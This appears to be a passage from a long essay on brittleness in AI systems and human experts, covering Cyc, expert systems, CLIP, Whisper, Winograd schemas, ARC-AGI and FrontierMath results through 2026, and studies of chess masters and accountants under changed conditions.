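This would be generalisation in the full sense, since nobody wrote the medical rule. The difficulty is telling good suggestions from bad ones. The procedure could just as easily turn a rule about negotiating a surrender into medical advice. Lenat and colleagues joked that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves, and planned to give Cyc further rules about which analogies were worth pursuing. They wrote that the test of the idea would be Cyc's performance once it had enough specific knowledge.

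### What Cyc cost and what it could do

By 1995, Cyc had taken a person-century of work. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, put its size at about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions, such as "You have to be awake to eat". He warned against reading much into these counts, because one assertion can replace many. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single assertion that any two are unrelated unless one is a type of the other made a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A well-chosen general rule can cover many cases that nobody has considered individually.

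In 2001, the journalist Clive Thompson reported that Cyc had once concluded a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting. Cyc's staff had told it that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. The repair was to add the missing fact, as it would have been for the pregnant man.

Cyc was still growing decades later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, gives the eventual totals as 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about $7 a rule. The project took four times the money (ignoring inflation) and ten times the labour originally estimated.

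Cyc's results are much harder to determine than its cost. Lenat described working prototypes, including one that checked personnel records and could detect an employee listed as hired before birth. In a 2019 presentation, he claimed that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer medical researchers' queries at the Cleveland Clinic were in the system before that project began. If so, the project was reusing Cyc's general knowledge, but finding out whether that knowledge improved the answers would require a comparison with the same system without it. In a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to the approach, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do.

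The breadth hypothesis was therefore never tested as its proponents wanted. Cyc's history is good evidence that writing down common sense takes far longer than they expected, but weak evidence about whether a system with enough of it would fail gently, because no one measured how Cyc's performance fell as questions became less familiar. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for more than logic, but adds that he never managed to use it himself.

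The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had objected to the plan itself in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to building a system, without first developing a theory of meaning. In his view, a statement's meaning depends on the situation in which someone uses it, and a store of written statements leaves that out. Lenat and Feigenbaum's general answer to theoretical objections was to build the system and see what went wrong.

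Cyc's builders ran into something like Smith's problem when they found that most of their assertions held only in certain circumstances. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but this isn't true in the dark or during heart surgery. The builders therefore attached each assertion to one or more explicit contexts, each with its own assumptions. This worked for contexts that somebody had thought to describe, so it again depended on coverage.

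### Deeper models of how things work

Other researchers thought expert systems needed a different kind of knowledge. They called a rule linking a symptom to a disease "shallow" because it records that the two occur together but not why. A "deep" system would have a model of the mechanism and could reason from it when the rules failed.

*What is a deep expert system?* (Keravnou and Washbrook, 1989) reviews several such designs. Randall Davis's program for finding faults in electronic circuits describes each component by rules that run in both directions, from inputs to output and back. Suppose a multiplier receives 2 and 3, and an adder adds 4 to the result. The circuit should give 10, but it gives 9. If the adder works, the multiplier must have produced 9 − 4 = 5 and is faulty. If the multiplier works, the fault is in the adder. The program needs no rule about what an output of 9 means, so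 it can handle faults its builders never listed.

The program begins by assuming a single, constant fault. If no such fault fits the measurements, it drops that assumption and considers several faults at once, then intermittent ones, then faulty sensors. This lets it degrade gracefully, but the method depends on someone having listed the assumptions and on a circuit diagram that describes the device almost completely, and medicine has no comparable description of the human body.

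Chandrasekaran and Mittal disputed the need for deep models at run time. They argued that an expert can work through the deep model in advance and "compile" the results into rules that solve every problem of a given type that the model could solve, and do so faster. The deep model would still be useful for explaining an answer. Their argument is correct if the compilation is complete, but experts can compile only the situations they think of, and brittleness appears in the situations they miss.

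Karp and Wilkins thought the contrast between deep and shallow methods was exaggerated. They found that the first expert systems, including MYCIN and Dendral, already used most of the methods that critics called deep. They also found too little evidence to blame the systems' sharp failures on shallow methods. The evidence supported only a general lack of knowledge as the cause, an explanation that Lenat and Feigenbaum also gave. The Calgary test of QMR complicates this explanation, because most of the diseases that QMR missed were in its knowledge base.

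### A billion words of text

With statistical systems, adding data takes much less work than writing rules. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to decide from the surrounding words whether a writer wants "principal" or "principle", "then" or "than". This task needs no human labelling because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Researchers had usually trained on a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill trained four kinds of program on up to a billion.

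All four programs were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly similar gain. The choice of program mattered less than the amount of text. The test articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which was kept out of the training text, so the experiment also tested transfer, and more text evidently helped the programs with a source they had not seen. But the billion words came from news, science, government and literature, and the study does not establish how much of the gain a billion words of one kind would have brought.

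In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. For many language tasks, a billion or so examples come close to including everything that people actually write, so the system hardly needs general rules. One of their examples was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with a matching piece from another. It worked badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions.

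This is explicitly an argument for coverage. If the collection contains nearly every case, generalising to the rest matters little. The argument works well for tasks in which the same cases keep recurring, but poorly where a mistake on any rare case does serious harm or where new kinds of case keep appearing.

### CLIP and the variety of its training pictures

Adding pictures of the same kind had done little for the effective robustness of image classifiers. CLIP was the first clear exception on a large scale. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together and less similar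 when they don't. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a throne", one for each category, and chooses the closest, so it needs no ImageNet training pictures.

Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet, that had the same accuracy on the ordinary test.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
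| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The two models score the same on the ordinary test, so the difference between them in each of the other rows is also their difference in effective robustness. The difference on ImageNet-A is inflated because that test consists of pictures that a model closely related to the ResNet-101 had misclassified. The gains on the other tests are still large enough to matter.

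The advantage is easy to lose. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy on the ordinary test rose by 9.2 points. Average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, which a developer who checked only the ordinary test would have missed.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, considered five possible causes of its greater robustness: the number of training pictures, where they came from, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in testing, and the training objective. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's own training pictures and trained a model on these pairs by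 CLIP's method. It was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so captions and CLIP's training objective were not enough by themselves. Across all their experiments, the variety of the training pictures explained most of the gain in robustness, and the other four factors explained little.

### What happens without the look-alikes

CLIP may do well on sketches simply because its training data, collected from the web, contains so many of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They took a large public collection of web pictures, removed those that resembled a test picture more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test pictures can't be the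 main explanation.

That procedure removed only the closest matches and left many other sketches in the collection. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed drawings and other renditions entirely. A CLIP model trained only on the remaining natural photographs did much worse on such images than one whose training included them. The researchers concluded that web-scale training had largely created an illusion of generalisation.

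"Illusion" is a little strong, given the earlier result. Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP generalises well from some sketches to other sketches, but much less well from photographs to sketches. Most of its gain on unusual styles seems to come from having seen those styles in training. That works just as well for a user who needs to classify sketches, but it offers little protection against a style that the web doesn't contain.

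### The price of covering rare things

Coverage becomes expensive for rare concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of examples)

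Suppose that a model gets 40% of pictures right for a concept with 1,000 training examples, and that *b* is 10 points.

| Training examples of the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |
| 10,000,000 | 80% |

The first ten points required 9,000 more examples, and the last ten required 9 million. If the concept appears in one web picture in a million, a developer who simply collects more of the web would need ten trillion pictures to find 10 million examples.

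The relationship held when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for the similarity between training and test pictures. It is still a correlation across concepts, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons, as an obscure species of bird is harder to name than a cat. A better training method could also raise the slope *b*, and developers can deliberately look for rare examples. But the finding counts against the hope that ordinary web collection will be enough to handle rare cases.

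### Synthetic text and invented tasks

Developers can also generate the missing examples. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand language models on different mixtures of web text and model-written text. With enough training data, models trained on one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy in text prediction five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Reworded pages alone gave no such speedup. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks were notably worse at predicting many other kinds of text, especially when training data was limited. Synthetic text seems useful as a supplement to varied material but a poor replacement for it.

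For models that act as agents, developers can add variety to the training data by inventing tasks. In its report on the model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes generating 1,827 artificial environments, each with tools and tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as planning a trip under many constraints. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model on three outside tests of tool use, while reinforcement learning on only programming and web search did not. This direct comparison supports the same conclusion as CLIP, that variety matters more than quantity of one kind. However, the outside tests also involved calling tools to complete a task, so they don't show how far the improvement would extend beyond tool use.

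How a model is trained matters as well as what it is trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on tasks with one set of rules and tested it with another. In a navigation task, the training instructions used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". The model initially got 80.8% of its steps right under the new rule. Further training on worked examples reduced this to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. In a card game where the new rule changed the value of the face cards, worked examples lowered success from 11.5% to 3.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 15.0%.

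These tests isolate generalisation better than most, because the additional training did not include the new rule. They show that generalisation can improve with more training, but that the wrong kind of training can almost destroy it. A score of 15% is still poor, and two tasks are too few to establish that reinforcement learning generally has this advantage.

### Joining Cyc to a language model

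Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), proposes combining the two remedies. Lenat and Marcus accept that language models are broader and better at ordinary English than Cyc ever was, but Cyc can show each step of its reasoning. They suggest that Cyc could check a language model's answers, reject those that contradict common sense, and generate large numbers of true statements for the model to learn from. They also suggest that the model could translate English into Cyc's formal language and propose new assertions for people to approve.

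In the car wash question, a checker with the rule that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed would reject "walk" whatever the distance. But the model would first have to translate the question correctly, including the unstated goal of getting the car there, which its wrong answer left out. Cyc would also need the relevant rule, or a more general one from which it could work out the answer in time. Cyc once had a fully general reasoning program to fall back on when its specialised ones failed. By Lenat's account, it was so slow that the system ran faster without it, and his company switched it off in 2010.

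## Old tests given again to newer systems

Most of these trials compared systems of the same period. To find out whether a later paradigm fixed an earlier failure, researchers have to give a newer system the test that exposed the failure. This provides the most direct evidence, but a higher score from the newer system can be misleading.

### How to read a retest

To show that a newer system is less brittle than an older one, both must be given the same test, scored in the same way. The answers must also be absent from the newer system's training data, which is harder to ensure because a test well known enough to repeat has usually been on the web for years. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar cases must also narrow, because a system that is better overall will make fewer errors on unfamiliar cases even if it is just as brittle.

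Suppose an old system gets 10% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones wrong, and compare it with three possible successors.

| System | Familiar cases wrong | Unfamiliar cases wrong | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Better by the same amount everywhere | 2% | 22% | 20 points | 11 |
| Twice as accurate everywhere | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| Better on unfamiliar cases only | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |

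The system that improved by the same amount everywhere still drops 20 points on unfamiliar cases, so it is as brittle as the old one. The system that halved all its errors is harder to judge. Its smaller drop benefits users, but it is still three times as likely to get an unfamiliar case wrong as a familiar one, so the new method gave no particular help with unfamiliar cases.

A failure is largely cured if the gap nearly disappears on both original and new cases, and reduced if the gap shrinks but remains. It has moved if the old test no longer shows it but a harder or less familiar test does.

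### Speech recognition after Whisper

By 2015, a speech recogniser had matched people on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, getting 5.3% of words wrong against their 5.8%. Six years later, the best recogniser got 1.4% wrong. Yet recognisers trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, point out that the LibriSpeech comparison was unfair because the recognisers, unlike the people, had trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech.

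Radford and Kim, who had also worked on CLIP, took a similar approach to speech. Their team trained a recogniser called Whisper on 680,000 hours of web recordings and the transcripts that came with them, without using training data from the standard tests. They compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an older model trained on LibriSpeech, that had the same error rate on LibriSpeech.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0, words wrong | Whisper, words wrong |
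|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean readings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Across the 12 collections other than LibriSpeech, the average error rate was 31.2% for the older model, wav2vec 2.0, and 13.4% for Whisper. That was 28.5 points higher than on LibriSpeech for wav2vec 2.0 and 10.7 points higher for Whisper. Some of Whisper's increase must come from recordings that are hard for anyone.

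The gap does narrow in this comparison, as the test requires, but the older model was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not. Whisper was trained on audio from the web, and nobody can list everything the web contains. The team removed overlaps between the training data and the test material only where they thought the risk was high, as with the TED talks. They also used Whisper's mistakes to develop the program that standardises transcripts before scoring, so it may favour Whisper slightly.

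Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, as it did for CLIP. A mid-sized Whisper model trained on a 2% sample of the recordings had an average error rate of 14.4% in English, compared with 9.9% for the same model trained on all of them. The sample was presumably about as varied as the whole. The team did not train a model on the same number of hours from a single source, which would have settled the question.

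The two rows for meetings cover the same meetings, recorded with headsets and with a distant microphone, so comparing them roughly repeats Lippmann's microphone test. With the distant microphone, the error rate rose by 30.6 percentage points for the older model, wav2vec 2.0, and by 19.5 for Whisper. Whisper's increase was smaller in absolute terms but not in proportion, since its error rate more than doubled while wav2vec 2.0's rose by a factor of 1.8.

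Lippmann's recognisers failed most dramatically in noise, and here newer systems have improved much more. When Radford and colleagues added pub noise to speech, many of the 14 recognisers they compared with Whisper did better than it at low noise levels, but all of them did worse than it once the noise was loud. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested British listeners, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on speech in artificial noise and in pub noise, with and without face masks. People beat every system except the large version of Whisper, which did better than they did in every condition except pub noise. Newer systems have largely overcome the problem of noise for English speech, but the exception matters because pub noise is closer than artificial noise to the conditions in which people actually talk.

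Error rates tend to be higher for less common languages, which have less training data. Radford and colleagues found that a language's error rate roughly halved with every sixteenfold increase in its training hours. On that trend, a language with 100 hours and an error rate of 40% would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 to reach 10%.

Like the older recognisers, Whisper also turns some sounds that are not speech into fluent sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. Readers cannot spot these without listening to the recording.

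### Neural parsers and the Brown corpus

In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019), Fried, Kitaev and Klein repeated the kind of experiment that Gildea had run on statistical parsers. They trained parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on the Brown corpus, medical abstracts and text from the web. Some of the parsers were older statistical ones, and others used a deep network to score possible phrases.

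The neural parsers made fewer errors than the older parsers, but their error rates rose by about the same proportion on new kinds of text. Fried and colleagues then added to the neural parsers a network such as BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of ordinary text. This cut errors substantially on every collection, but the proportional reduction was no larger on the new kinds of text than on the Wall Street Journal.

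So the relative loss did not shrink, although the absolute loss did. For example, the first stage of McClosky and colleagues' parser fell 10.3 points short of a perfect F-measure on the Journal and 17.1 points short on Brown. If a newer parser halved both shortfalls, they would be about 5.2 and 8.6. The gap would fall from 6.8 points to 3.4, while the ratio stayed at about 1.7. Parsing has become less brittle, but as a by-product of better parsing in general.

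It is a little surprising that the proportional gain on Brown was not larger, because BERT's training text included thousands of novels and much of Brown is fiction. The labelled trees still came only from the Journal, which may have limited how much the parser could benefit from BERT's broader training text. Fried and colleagues did find that taking the structure of the whole tree into account, rather than scoring each phrase separately, helped parsers more on unfamiliar text.

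### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to work out what "it" refers to.

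Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed using such pairs of sentences to test common sense. They wanted pairs that a program could not solve by counting which words tend to occur together. In the only formal contest, held in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, programs built on large language models and trained further on similar sentences had passed 90%.

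GPT-3 scored 88% on the Winograd schemas in 2020 without further training for the test. OpenAI's researchers then searched its training data and found 132 of the 273 schemas there. The score was only 2.6 points lower on the schemas with no sign of overlap, so memorising can't explain most of the result. This is better evidence than most retests provide, because few developers have published such a check.

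Researchers still disagreed about what the high scores meant. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) assembled about 44,000 new problems of this kind and filtered out those that a program could solve from word associations. The best system scored 79%, and people scored 94%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) objected to the scoring because a program that always picks the trophy gets one sentence of the pair right without understanding either. They gave credit only when a program got both sentences right, which a guesser does 25% of the time. Under this rule, the language models they tested did no better than chance unless first trained on similar problems.

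Two of the test's inventors, Davis and Morgenstern, accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) that systems had beaten the test, but not that those systems had common sense. Their reservation was reasonable, because Elazar and colleagues' objection was sound for the models of the time and anyone could check it. The objection is much weaker against current models, which handle far harder sentences than those in the test.

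Newer systems seem to fail in the same way on different questions. Resolving "it" in the trophy sentence and recommending driving to the car wash both require applying an unstated fact about ordinary objects. In February 2026, models that would have resolved the trophy sentence easily were still recommending walking to the car wash. One difference is that the question in a Winograd schema is about the relevant objects, which draws attention to them, while the car wash question doesn't mention where the car is.

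### Grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 so that remembering old tasks would be of little use. Each task has its own hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which the rule turns the first grid into the second, and then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

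The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the test's history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of small programs. In the following years, language models did badly regardless of size. In 2024, a contestant reached 53.5% with a network that trained further on each task's examples before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% that December, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice tasks.

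The best models now score 98.5% on these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the public practice tasks and 64% on a harder public set.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A typical task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The 2025 contest winner scored 24%. In 2026, four teams passed 85% on private tasks, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Contest programs run without internet access, so the private tasks could not have leaked to a company beforehand.

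A model can be familiar with a test even if none of the test's puzzles have leaked. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar grid puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or design. It cites a case in which Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as bare numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is strong evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it can't show how much of the score depended on it.

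### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games used for scoring are deliberately different from the 25 public ones. Practice on the public games or the earlier grid puzzles should therefore help only a little, which makes ARC-AGI-3 a fair retest of the weakness that the earlier puzzles were meant to expose.

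Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. Levels count more as they get later. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

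(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 47%

For the human baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is a mid-range count among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

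At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Slow play alone cannot explain this score, because the foundation stops a model after five times the usual human number of actions, and a model that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored about 4%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, a record at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since a model that goes from twice the human number of actions to the same number quadruples its score. But the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% still required a very large improvement in play.

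### What the model may remember between moves

Those figures come from a standard setup used for every company's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. In an alternative setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the company's software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with this setup. Faisal gives both scores for two later models but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. That model's higher score appears in ARC Prize's *Results*.

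| Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns have different top models. This had already caused an argument in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that the model scored higher than Claude Opus 5 when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize replied that only a common setup allows a fair comparison between companies.

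Both positions are reasonable, but for a comparison with people, the provider's setup seems fairer, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and its scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% depending on how much it reasoned before each move. In the standard setup, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The lower scores look more like the result of poor memory than of a failure to cope with new games.

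Models can score much higher with software that people write specially for the games. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built such software around Claude Opus 4.6, using three public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game outside those three, and left it at 0% on another. The software worked on games that suited its strategy and failed on others, much as an expert system does. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan with it. Their score of about 99% is impressive, but it comes from the public games, which are easier, and they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result.

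A contest entry gives better evidence that the gains extend to unseen games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that plays the games offline on a single graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and does not adjust its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. However, a person designed the system for ARC, and so did some of the adapting.

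On this test, the old failure is largely gone from the strongest models. They score near 100% on games that differ from the public ones, so they cannot score much higher on the public games. ARC Prize's list of results shows that smaller models of the same generation still have the failure.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
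| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on the games, a gap that nobody could have predicted from their puzzle scores. Part of the gap might come from differences in setup, which the list does not label. Even so, these results look very much like the old pattern, in which a system does well on a familiar format and scores almost nothing on a new one.

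ARC Prize does not treat the high scores as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary life often lacks. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas rather than the discovery of someone else's rules. Low initial scores on that test won't be enough to show that models are brittle, because most people might do badly too.

### Mathematics and the difference between reach and robustness

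Scores have also risen steeply on FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can occupy a specialist for weeks. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

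This is a huge gain in reach, meaning how far a system's competence extends. It is much weaker evidence of robustness, meaning how well performance holds up when a case becomes unfamiliar. Tier 4 has no set of familiar problems to compare with unfamiliar ones. Its problems are all very hard, and a model's score can rise from 5% to 97.6% because its range now includes such problems, regardless of how it performs just outside that range. OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the score is less reliable than one from a fully private test. That is no reason to doubt the ability itself, because AI systems have since proved theorems whose proofs could not have been in the training data.

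To measure robustness, Epoch could alter the problems and compare the two scores, as Spiess and colleagues did with computer programs.

Low scores need the same caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of its general ranking, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Failures may well have moved to this kind of work, since it is less tidy than a puzzle or a theorem. But the models could equally be moderately good at all of it and still fall short of a fixed standard.

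## Human experts under changed conditions

Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that expert systems fail abruptly at the edge of their knowledge, which they called the knowledge cliff, while people fail more gradually, but they did not measure how people fail. Psychologists have done this by changing tasks that experts do well. Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, reviews many of these experiments and argues that human expertise is also brittle, much like software that seems reliable until its input changes slightly. If that is right, brittleness may come with specialised knowledge of any kind, and not only with the way people build machines.

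### Chess masters and random boards

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a chess position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. For others, the researchers scattered the pieces at random.

| Player | Pieces right, real position | Pieces right, random position |
|---|---|---|
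| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

The master's recall drops from 16 pieces to 2 on a random board, which is as steep as most of the machine failures. Chase and Simon argue that people can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but a master recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces, called chunks, and stores each as one item. A random board contains few such groups.

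The experiment had only one player at each level, and each saw two random boards of this kind. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, brought together 13 such experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest on random boards in all but the original one. Players rated 400 Elo points higher, enough to score about ten of every eleven points against the weaker player, recalled five more pieces on a real board but only one more on a random board. Scattering the pieces therefore removed about four-fifths of the experts' advantage. Gobet and Waters later tested this directly and also found that some advantage remained.

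The advantage chess masters keep in recalling random boards need not come from any general skill. Gobet and Simon's computer model of chess memory, which learned chunks from real games, recalled more of a random board the more chunks it had stored, because a few familiar patterns appear by chance. Masters may likewise recall more simply because they know more patterns.

Remembering random boards is also not part of playing chess, and Kilov accepts that an expert need not be good at it. *Mental Imagery and Chunks* (Waters and Gobet, 2008) tested a milder change, placing the pieces on the intersections between squares. The 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, recalled positions much less well than when the pieces were in their usual places, even when the positions came from real games. The computer model used in the study assumes that players must shift each piece back to its square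 in the mind's eye before they can recognise a group. If so, the players still had their knowledge but needed more time to use it, much as a language model has to do extra work when the words of a mathematics problem are reversed.

### New rules for bridge players and accountants

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Some changes affected only its appearance, and others affected its structure. (Giving the next lead to whoever played the lowest card instead of the highest would be a structural change.)

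Later accounts of the results differ. Kilov writes that any change of rules generally hurt experts more than novices. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, gives a narrower account: the deep changes hurt experts more, while changes of appearance hurt novices more. It adds that the experts still played the modified game better than the novices. An expert who drops from 90 to 70 on some scale has lost more than a novice who drops from 50 to 45, but is still the better choice of partner.

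Expert accountants did do worse than novices in a study by Marchant and colleagues, described in *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998). After both groups read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard deductions, the experts were less likely to apply it correctly. This result is more worrying than the one from bridge, because tax law really does change and keeping up with it is part of the job. The experts knew the new rule, having just read it, but apparently their old habit got in the way, and a habit is harder to remove than an outdated rule in an expert system, which the maintainers can delete.

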